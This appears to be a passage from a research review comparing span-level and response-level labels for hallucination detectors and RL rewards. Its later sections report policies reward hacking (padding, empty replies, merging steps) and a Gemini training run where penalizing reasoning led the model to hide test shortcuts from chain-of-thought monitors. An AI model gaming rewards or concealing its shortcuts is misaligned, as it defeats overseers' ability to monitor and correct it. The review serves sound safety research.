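The probes did as well on medical answers as on familiar ones, but they were still far from reliable. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the probe with adapters caught 71% of the hallucinated ones.

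Mathematical solutions have no entities to label, so the researchers gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token and tested whether wrong solutions scored higher than right ones. Probes trained on names and dates reached an AUC of about 0.87. Length may account for some of this. If the token scores were noise and wrong solutions were twice as long as right ones, a wrong solution would have the higher maximum two thirds of the time, for an AUC of 0.67. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 0.845, slightly below semantic entropy's 0.852, though adapters raised the probe's score to about 0.88.

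Obeso and colleagues also trained linear probes on only long or only short answers. On short answers, probes trained on long ones came within 0.05 AUC of those trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones, however many training examples they had. Easily obtained labels on trivia answers therefore can't replace labels on long text.

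Transfer between language models was better. The researchers trained a probe with adapters for each of five models, and it usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC when it checked another model's text. All five probes did better on text from smaller models, perhaps because a large model's text includes true facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, so the smaller model's probe can't identify them as true. Checking another model's text also requires running that text through the probe's own model, which takes more compute than reading activations that already exist.

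None of these runs included a second detector trained on response labels for the same answers, so they show that detectors trained on span labels can transfer, but not whether they transfer better than detectors trained on response labels.

Probes trained on short trivia answers did worse on long text than probes trained on long answers. Each trivia answer has a single labelled entity, so its label is in effect a label for the whole response. But the two training sets also differed in length, number of claims per answer and kinds of entity, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

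A length gap can also come from the design of the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a redesigned probe trained only on short inputs had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for an older design trained on long inputs. A second redesigned probe, which averages over neighbouring tokens before taking a maximum so that one stray token has less effect, performed about as well.

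### Checking answers against documents

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) tested one of Obeso and colleagues' probes on a different task, which was to detect statements that the supplied documents don't support. They compared it with LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth's span labels, and with their own detector, trained on token labels made by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives token-level AUCs as percentages.

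| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 95.6 (same dataset as training) | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe | 70.1 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| RAGognizer | 90.3 | 93.3 (same dataset as training) | 77.0 |

LettuceDetect lost 27 to 35 points on datasets other than its own. RAGognizer lost only 3 points on RAGTruth and 16 on HDM-Bench, where no detector did well. Both learned from local labels, so the size of the labelled unit can't explain the difference. Their networks and training data also differed. Half of the questions in RAGognizer's training data came with documents that didn't contain the answer, which may have taught it to check the documents more carefully.

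The probe trained on entities transferred better when it only had to judge whole responses, with AUCs of 78.1, 83.3 and 76.3 on the same three datasets and 94.9 on a fourth. A change in what counts as a hallucination seems to hurt performance less in judging whole responses than in locating hallucinations within them, though the measures aren't directly comparable.

The definition matters most when there are no documents. Ridder and colleagues also tested the detectors on questions that they could judge only from a model's own knowledge. LettuceDetect's AUC fell to 30.9, worse than guessing, while the probe from Obeso and colleagues scored highest at 72.3.

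### From mathematics to code

Min and colleagues trained their detector, TokenHD, on about 49,000 math solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, most of which contained errors. Four other models, called critics, labeled the tokens. The researchers merged these labels, weighting the critics so that the result came as close as possible to reference labels on a small validation set. o4-mini got about 60% of the weight, GPT-4.1 about 30% and QwQ-32B about 9%. Measured against the reference labels, the merged labels had an F1 of 78.2 with these weights and 60.2 with equal ones.

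Because wrong tokens are rare, the researchers give them more weight in the loss. If f is the share of wrong tokens in a solution, a is the merged label of a token and s is the detector's score, the token's loss is

L = −[ (1 − f) a log s + f (1 − a) log(1 − s) ].

If 5% of tokens are wrong, an error on a wrong token counts 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as much as an error on a correct token.

The smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored a token F1 of 63.6 on faulty solutions to MATH-500 problems. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times as large and one of the four critics, scored 55.1. But the small detector also flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference marks, so the scores measure agreement with those two models.

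The researchers then tested the 8-billion-parameter version on new subjects and on text by another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also retrained it on a mixture that added coding problems and solutions by Gemini.

| Test text | Written by | F1, trained on mathematics | F1, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Code-Elo | GPT-4o-mini | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | 41.3 | 70.2 |
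| MATH-500 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Code-Elo | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.6 | 56.8 |

The version trained on mathematics scored between 64 and 66 on science, physics and finance questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, with no drop in performance. Like answers to mathematics questions, these answers involve calculations and written arguments, while code looks quite different. The average score was 61.0 on faulty answers under 500 tokens and 63.7 on those over 1,000, so length mattered little.

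The drop on Gemini's mathematics is harder to explain. Unfamiliar wording probably isn't the main cause, because training on more of Gemini's solutions raised the score by only a point. The score may have dropped because Gemini's faulty solutions contain a smaller share of wrong tokens. A detector that catches 60% of wrong tokens and flags 2% of correct ones has an F1 of 61 if 5% of the tokens are wrong, but only 34 if 1% are. The AUCs that Obeso and colleagues report don't depend on this share, which may be one reason transfer between models looks easier in their tests.

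Min and colleagues also compared TokenHD with the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, copying the PRM's score for each step to every token in that step. TokenHD scored 30 to 57 points higher on five test sets, but this method puts the PRM at a severe disadvantage. If an error takes up 10 of the 40 tokens in a step, a PRM that flags exactly the right step has a precision of 25% and an F1 of 40%.

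The same handicap applies in every subject, so it doesn't obviously explain why the PRM's score fell from 34.6 on MATH-500 to 8.1 on graduate-level science questions while TokenHD's changed little. Token labels may transfer better than step labels, but a PRM also depends on how the text is divided into steps, and that division may work less well outside mathematics. The PRM was also trained on local labels, so the comparison doesn't show how well response labels transfer.

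### Keywords or missing context

Fang and colleagues support their claim about keywords with an illustrated example and the test in which two token-trained detectors tended to stop harmful responses too early. A detector that reacts to keywords would stop responses too early, but early stopping has other possible causes.

*FreoStream* (2026) attributes false alarms in streaming detectors to missing context. The words "To kill" could be followed by "a frozen program" or "a neighbour", and a detector can't reliably predict which, whatever labels it was trained on. The labels can also encourage early alarms, since the Qwen team placed its token labels partly by using rollouts, which reflect what is likely to come next.

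The results on whole responses also suggest that any overfitting is limited. Qwen3Guard comes in a streaming version with token labels and an ordinary version that judges complete text. In Fang and colleagues' own comparison, the streaming version's average F1 on three sets of responses was 1.0 to 2.9 points lower, depending on model size. Part of this small gap could arise because the streaming version has to decide before the text is complete. Severe overfitting to keywords should have produced a larger gap, unless the same keywords also work on these test sets.

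Like detectors trained on token labels, those trained on response labels can learn to rely on keywords if they score a response by its highest token score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) notes that taking this maximum biases a probe towards the single most alarming token.

There is fairly good evidence that these detectors stop too early, but only weak evidence that token labels are the cause. A better test would keep running the detector past the point where it stops. If its score falls after "a frozen program", it lacked context, and if the score stays high, it is probably reacting to the word "kill".

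### An older comparison

Research on text classification compares the two kinds of label more directly. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers on the same texts with and without highlighted evidence. The sentiment classifiers used 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated, and were tested on other film reviews and five new datasets, including tweets and product and restaurant reviews. The inference classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

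The table compares training on verdicts alone with training on both verdicts and highlights, using the language models BERT and ELECTRA. Scores are accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference. Scores on new data are averaged over the new datasets.

| Task and model | Familiar data, verdicts | Familiar data, with highlights | New data, verdicts | New data, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 85.9 | 89.9 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
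| Sentiment, ELECTRA | 93.2 | 91.8 | 76.8 | 80.1 |
| Inference, BERT | 88.7 | 89.8 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| Inference, ELECTRA | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.7 | 82.7 |

On sentiment classification, highlights helped ELECTRA only on new data, which fits the optimistic prediction. They helped BERT more on familiar data, so they improved the classifier without making it generalize better. On natural language inference, their effect on BERT was indistinguishable from chance, and they made ELECTRA worse.

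Katakkar and colleagues suggest this is because annotators had highlighted about 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews, but about 80% in the inference data. "Enchanting" is praise almost anywhere, while "dog" can support or contradict a sentence depending on the sentence it is paired with. If this explanation is right, span labels may help more with abusive language, where some phrases are abusive in most contexts, than with hallucinations, where the same words can be true of one document and false of another.

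Other studies disagree about whether such highlights help with natural language inference. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) cites two in which they improved a classifier and three that didn't find this. For sentiment, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) offers some evidence that highlights mark the real cause of the label. Replacing highlighted words with random ones in the training texts lowered accuracy more on new datasets than on familiar ones.

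Katakkar and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison at equal annotation time. If highlighting doubles the time per review, 600 highlighted reviews take as long as 1,200 plain ones. Their linear classifier reached 74.5% on restaurant reviews when trained on the 600 highlighted reviews and 55.7% when trained on the 1,200 plain ones. But the plain classifier did little better than guessing on all the new datasets, and few modern detectors would be that easy to beat. Highlighting every text may also be unnecessary, since BERT and ELECTRA gained about as much on new sentiment data when only a quarter of the reviews had highlights.

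### The missing experiment

None of the recent detector studies described here compares the two kinds of label on new domains using the same texts and budget. Yu, Jiang and colleagues come closest. Their span reward helped on a type of text new to their detector, but they didn't use equal budgets. For reward models, Lightman and colleagues' process reward model still outperformed their outcome reward model on new exams, though the two were trained on different data.

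A proper test could start with 1,000 long answers in which people have marked every error. If marking takes twice as long as giving a verdict, it needs three detectors:

| Detector | Training answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | spans |
| B | the same 1,000 | verdicts |
| C | those 1,000 and 1,000 more | verdicts |

Comparing A with B shows what the locations add, and comparing A with C shows whether they are worth the extra time. The time ratio must be measured on the same answers, because published ratios vary widely.

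As in a test on familiar text, all three detectors need the same network and equally careful tuning, and B and C should also train with the verdict copied to every token. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compared a token-trained detector with answer-trained ones on the same two datasets. The token-trained detector had the highest average precision for verdicts in four of six tests, though two of those leads were smaller than 0.001. But it also compares a model's activations with and without the source documents, which the others don't do, so we can't attribute its wins or losses to the labels.

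The test sets should change one thing at a time: the subject, the length or the model that wrote the answers. When TokenHD checks code by Gemini, both the subject and the model change. The same annotators should label all the test sets under the same rules, so that a new definition of a hallucination isn't mistaken for a failure to transfer. Researchers should report AUCs along with F1 at a threshold set on familiar data, because a detector can rank tokens well on a new subject and still need a different threshold. For each test set, they should also report A's lead over B minus its lead on familiar data. For sentiment classifiers trained with and without highlights, this difference was 4.6 points for ELECTRA and −1.8 points for BERT.

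The experiment should also include harmless answers full of words that annotators often marked, and faulty answers that contain none of those words. If training on span labels mainly teaches keywords, A will wrongly flag more of the harmless answers than B does and miss more of the faulty ones.

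## What happens when a model is trained against the signal

Optimization is a harder test of a training signal than unfamiliar text, because the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores highest, including the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one solution in 10,000 is worthless but gets a top score. Best-of-N with eight candidates will include such a solution on fewer than one problem in 1,000, so the effect is small. But a training run that samples 512 solutions per step will include one about every 20 steps, and each time the update will make similar solutions more likely. Researchers call this exploitation of the reward model's mistakes reward hacking.

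In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model (PRM) on the human step labels in PRM800K. When they used it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it got 62.6% of the problems right, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But when they used it as a reward in standard reinforcement learning, which adds up the step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. To choose solutions, they had relied mainly on the lowest step scores instead.

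### Eleven points for a wrong solution

Suppose each correct step earns 1 point and each wrong step earns 0. One solution reaches the right answer in six correct steps. Another has twelve steps, of which one is wrong and many are padding.

| Rule | Six sound steps | Twelve steps, one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 11 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |

Summing the step scores ranks the flawed solution well above the correct one. Deducting a point for the error would only lower the flawed solution's total from 11 to 10, and a policy could offset a larger deduction with more padding. The mean ranks the two solutions correctly, but a policy that can't fix its mistake can still raise its score by padding, because a solution with one wrong step scores 0.83 if it has six steps and 0.92 if it has twelve. The minimum is 0 at either length, so padding doesn't raise it.

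Wu and colleagues' toxicity reward avoids this problem in another way. It is based on changes in the whole text's score, so a sentence that doesn't change the score gets no reward. The binary retrieval-augmented reward works more like a minimum, since true claims can't offset a false one, however many there are.

### Training on the worst step

Cheng and colleagues train the policy on the lowest step score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its return, because the earlier steps led to it, and later steps get 0. To do this without rewriting the training code, they rescale each score rᵢ and then add the results as usual:

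rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5 give a weighted sum of almost exactly −0.5.

One training example has nine steps. The first three set out an approach, and the rest carry it out with several mistakes. Adding the raw scores gave the first three steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave every later step a negative advantage. Over many problems, this teaches a policy to describe a plan without solving the problem. With rescaled scores, all nine advantages were negative, and the first wrong step got the largest penalty, −0.32.

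The researchers trained three models on about 8,000 problems. The table gives the average percent accuracy of each run's best checkpoint on five mathematics tests. "Both" combines step scores with answer checks on only a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Untrained | Step scores, minimum | Answer checks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
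| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training on the sum of the step scores reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to about 30% by training step 80, even when the reward included answer checks. Runs that used the minimum step score instead needed only about 30% as many training steps as runs with answer checks alone to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has the highest figure in the table, gained four points from adding answer checks to step scores, but almost all of that gain came from one competition, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, its averages with and without the answer checks were nearly the same (45.4% and 46.0%). The two other models gained two to three points, so the combination probably helps, but by less than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain suggests.

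Reporting the best checkpoint also leaves out what happened later. When the researchers trained on step scores alone, the policy began to exploit the PRM at around step 270. It replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for "Thank you" can't account for the missing solution. Using the minimum step score as the response's score removes the incentive to pad but creates an incentive to stop early, because another step can never raise the score.

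The policy also controls where its steps begin and end. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step, which penalized solutions with many steps. The policy learned to write the whole solution as a single step, so the PRM had only one step to score.

Answer checks on 800 problems were enough to prevent the empty replies. But these checks also have a weakness, which appeared when the researchers doubled the step rewards. At training step 361, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still had the right answer, and training collapsed within five steps. Giving such solutions no reward for their answers didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition check missed.

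### When correct sentences take the blame

A pass-or-fail reward for the whole response doesn't encourage padding, but it penalizes the correct sentences along with the false one. The policy can avoid further penalties by fixing the error or by saying less, and saying less is often easier. Fine-Grained RLHF counters this with a separate reward for completeness. BALTO, developed by Li and colleagues, penalizes only the wrong tokens and gives the supported ones a bonus equal in total to the penalty.

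Li and colleagues argue that this also makes the updates less noisy. Let T now be the number of tokens in a response, N⁻ the number of wrong ones, and σ² the variance of one token's contribution to the update, which they assume is the same for every token. Before clipping and scaling, they prove that

- the variance with a response-level reward is at least Tσ²
- the variance with BALTO is at most 4 E[(N⁻)²] σ², where E denotes the average over responses.

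The factor of 4 appears because the penalties add up to N⁻ and the bonuses add up to another N⁻. In the worst case, the contributions are perfectly correlated, and the variance grows with (2N⁻)² = 4(N⁻)².

BALTO is therefore certain to be less noisy only if 4 E[(N⁻)²] is less than T. Responses of 400 tokens with 11 wrong ones don't meet this condition, since 4 × 11² = 484. But the actual reduction could still be large. If the contributions were independent and 200 tokens were supported, the variance would be about 12σ² for BALTO and 400σ² for the response-level method. On RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients were 7 to 11 times smaller on average than those of the response-level methods. Smaller gradients aren't an advantage by themselves, because a lower learning rate also shrinks the updates. The noise matters relative to the useful part of the update, and the theorem doesn't cover that ratio.

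A second theorem concerns the share p of responses that are free of hallucinations. With GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward, the average update shrinks in proportion to √(p(1 − p)) and nearly disappears when almost every response fails. BALTO still gets a strong signal then, because it can penalize the wrong tokens in each response. By the same theorem, GRPO's penalty for a rare failure, −√(p/(1 − p)), grows without limit as p approaches 1. This matters less in practice, because the largest possible penalty in a group of eight responses, the size used in these experiments, is −2.65.

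The researchers tested BALTO on RAGTruth, on financial questions from FinLLM-Eval, and on ConFiQA, where the supplied evidence deliberately contradicts known facts. Each cell for Qwen3-8B gives the percentage of responses without hallucinations, followed by a score for how much of the untrained model's information the responses kept.

| Training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
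| None | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| FSPO (adjusts a response-level reward token by token) | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

Response-level rewards improved faithfulness almost as much as BALTO did. On FinLLM-Eval, using the share of correct claims as the reward raised faithfulness from 34.6% to 91.7%. BALTO added less than a point, though it kept more information. Penalizing correct sentences is therefore inefficient, but it doesn't prevent training from working well.

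BALTO doesn't stop a model from giving less information, either. After BALTO training, Qwen3-4B's information score fell to 56.7 on RAGTruth and 42.1 on FinLLM-Eval. Its overall score, which is faithfulness multiplied by information, fell from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval.

The model that verified claims during training also judged faithfulness in the tests, but two other measures support the results. On ConFiQA, Qwen3-8B matched the reference answer 80.2% of the time when trained with BALTO and 74.4% with the best rival method. On the other two datasets, a separate judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, compared answers, and the rivals' win rates against BALTO were below 50% in 11 of 12 comparisons.

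### Getting the balance and the labels right

Changing one part of BALTO at a time shows how much depends on the balance. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval:

| Change | Without hallucinations | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| No bonus for supported tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Bonus of 1 for every supported token | 49.6 | 77.4 |
| Penalty for the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 |
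| 20% of wrong tokens go unlabelled | 87.5 | 55.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens labelled wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 |

A fixed bonus for each supported token has the same problem as summing step scores. If a response has 200 supported tokens and 10 wrong ones, the bonuses outweigh the penalties by 20 to 1, so the policy keeps more information but also hallucinates far more. Without the bonus, the policy's responses contain less information.

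The fixed bonus resembles RLFH, an earlier method described in *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2024). RLFH rewards true statements, penalizes false ones, and adds a reward for informative sentences to discourage refusals and very short answers. This informativeness reward grows with the logarithm of a sentence's total informativeness, so each additional fact in a sentence adds less reward. But the formula applies to each sentence separately. If the ratings enter it unchanged, one sentence with 10 points earns log 11, or 2.4, while two sentences with 5 points each earn 3.6 together. A policy could therefore gain by splitting its facts across more sentences. Li and colleagues' fixed-bonus test left out the informativeness reward, so the poor result doesn't apply to the complete method.

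Penalizing whole claims did clearly worse than penalizing only the few tokens at fault, which supports using narrow spans when the labels serve as rewards. The last two rows of the table are harder to compare because they involve different numbers of mislabelled tokens. In a response with 10 wrong tokens and 200 supported ones, labelling supported tokens as wrong affects 40 labels, while missing wrong tokens affects only 2. Li and colleagues conclude that the first kind of error does more damage, but a single miss could easily be worse than a single false alarm. A verifier still needs a low false-alarm rate, because there are so many correct tokens to mislabel.

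People checked 90 examples of the verifier's work. It caught 92.4% of the hallucinated claims, and 81.3% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. When it was right about a claim, 94.6% of the tokens it picked out belonged to the error. Its main weakness was deciding whether a claim was false, and finer labels don't help with that.

### Rewards from inside the model

Verifying every claim with a large model is expensive during training, so some researchers take the reward from a language model's internal activations instead. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma-3-12B-IT and Obeso and colleagues' questions for long factual answers:

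1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates the chance that each is false.
2. For each suspicious claim, the policy writes a short separate text that maintains, retracts or corrects it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Both learned from the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.
4. The original model rates whether the text is readable and on topic. The reward multiplies these ratings by the probe's score.

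Each reward applies to a whole text, but that text deals with only one claim, so there is little doubt about which claim the reward is for. Scoring 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from the corrections, and 35 from inserting them mid-answer, which seems to have made the model hallucinate less in the rest of the answer. With inserted corrections, the untrained model in the same system produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, so much of the benefit didn't require training against a probe.

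The probes that supplied the reward seem to have still worked after training. During training they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy couldn't inflate its reward by changing its own activations, though it could still do so by writing misleading text. Afterwards, Prasad and colleagues ran the same probes on the trained policy's activations and used them to choose among 32 attempts. The chosen attempts succeeded about as often as those chosen using the frozen copy's activations. Gemini's verdicts on the policy's outputs also became more favorable over the 360 training steps, whereas a policy that was exploiting the probes would have gained reward without getting better.

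This evidence comes from a fairly short run, and the comparison of activations used only one random seed. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results. The researchers say more optimization could plausibly defeat the probes.

The probes that look for suspicious claims were never part of the reward. Before training, the one that judges claims had an AUC of 0.94. On the trained policy, these probes caught 56% to 61% of hallucinations, and 85% to 88% of their flags were right. The AUC isn't comparable with these percentages, so the results don't show whether accuracy fell.

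*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses internal signals as a training reward, in systems that answer from retrieved documents.

How a probe combines its token scores also affects how easily a policy can evade it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that policies easily evaded probes that averaged over all tokens, and probes that read only the last token, by writing longer responses. Averaging lets harmless text dilute the score of a bad passage, just as padding raised the mean step score. Scoring each token separately didn't work well on long responses either. The researchers chose a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily and gives one score per response.

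### Penalties on written reasoning

Rewarding a model for its written reasoning carries a special risk, because developers also read that reasoning to find out what the model is doing. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from 2025, reports that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch cheating on coding tasks far better than one that sees only its actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the reward improved behaviour as long as the optimization was light. But a model penalized for writing "I'll special-case the tests" can avoid the penalty either by solving the problem honestly or by special-casing the tests without saying so.

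Google saw the second response in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026) quotes more of the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and separate from any production model. The 61% measures how often words about shortcuts appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a similar run where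 the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

Step labels can create the same pressure when they are used as rewards. If a process reward model gives low scores to suspicious-looking steps, the policy learns to write steps that look innocent. The risk is lower when the labels mark whether a calculation is correct and the rest of the solution depends on it, because a hidden mistake will often still make the answer wrong. Even then, a policy can write a tidy derivation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

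Google's run didn't compare step labels with response-level labels, so it isn't evidence that labeling smaller units causes concealment. A grader that reads the reasoning and gives the whole response one score would also reward leaving things out. The result also doesn't carry over directly to labels on final answers. If a policy avoids a penalty by removing a false date from its answer, the reader no longer sees the false date. But a policy that removes the mention of a shortcut from its reasoning can still take the shortcut.

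Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still use step labels to train a detector that reads the reasoning, as long as they don't use its outputs in the reward. Those outputs can still affect training indirectly. If a developer discards every model the detector flags and retrains, the model that finally passes may be the one that hides its shortcuts best.
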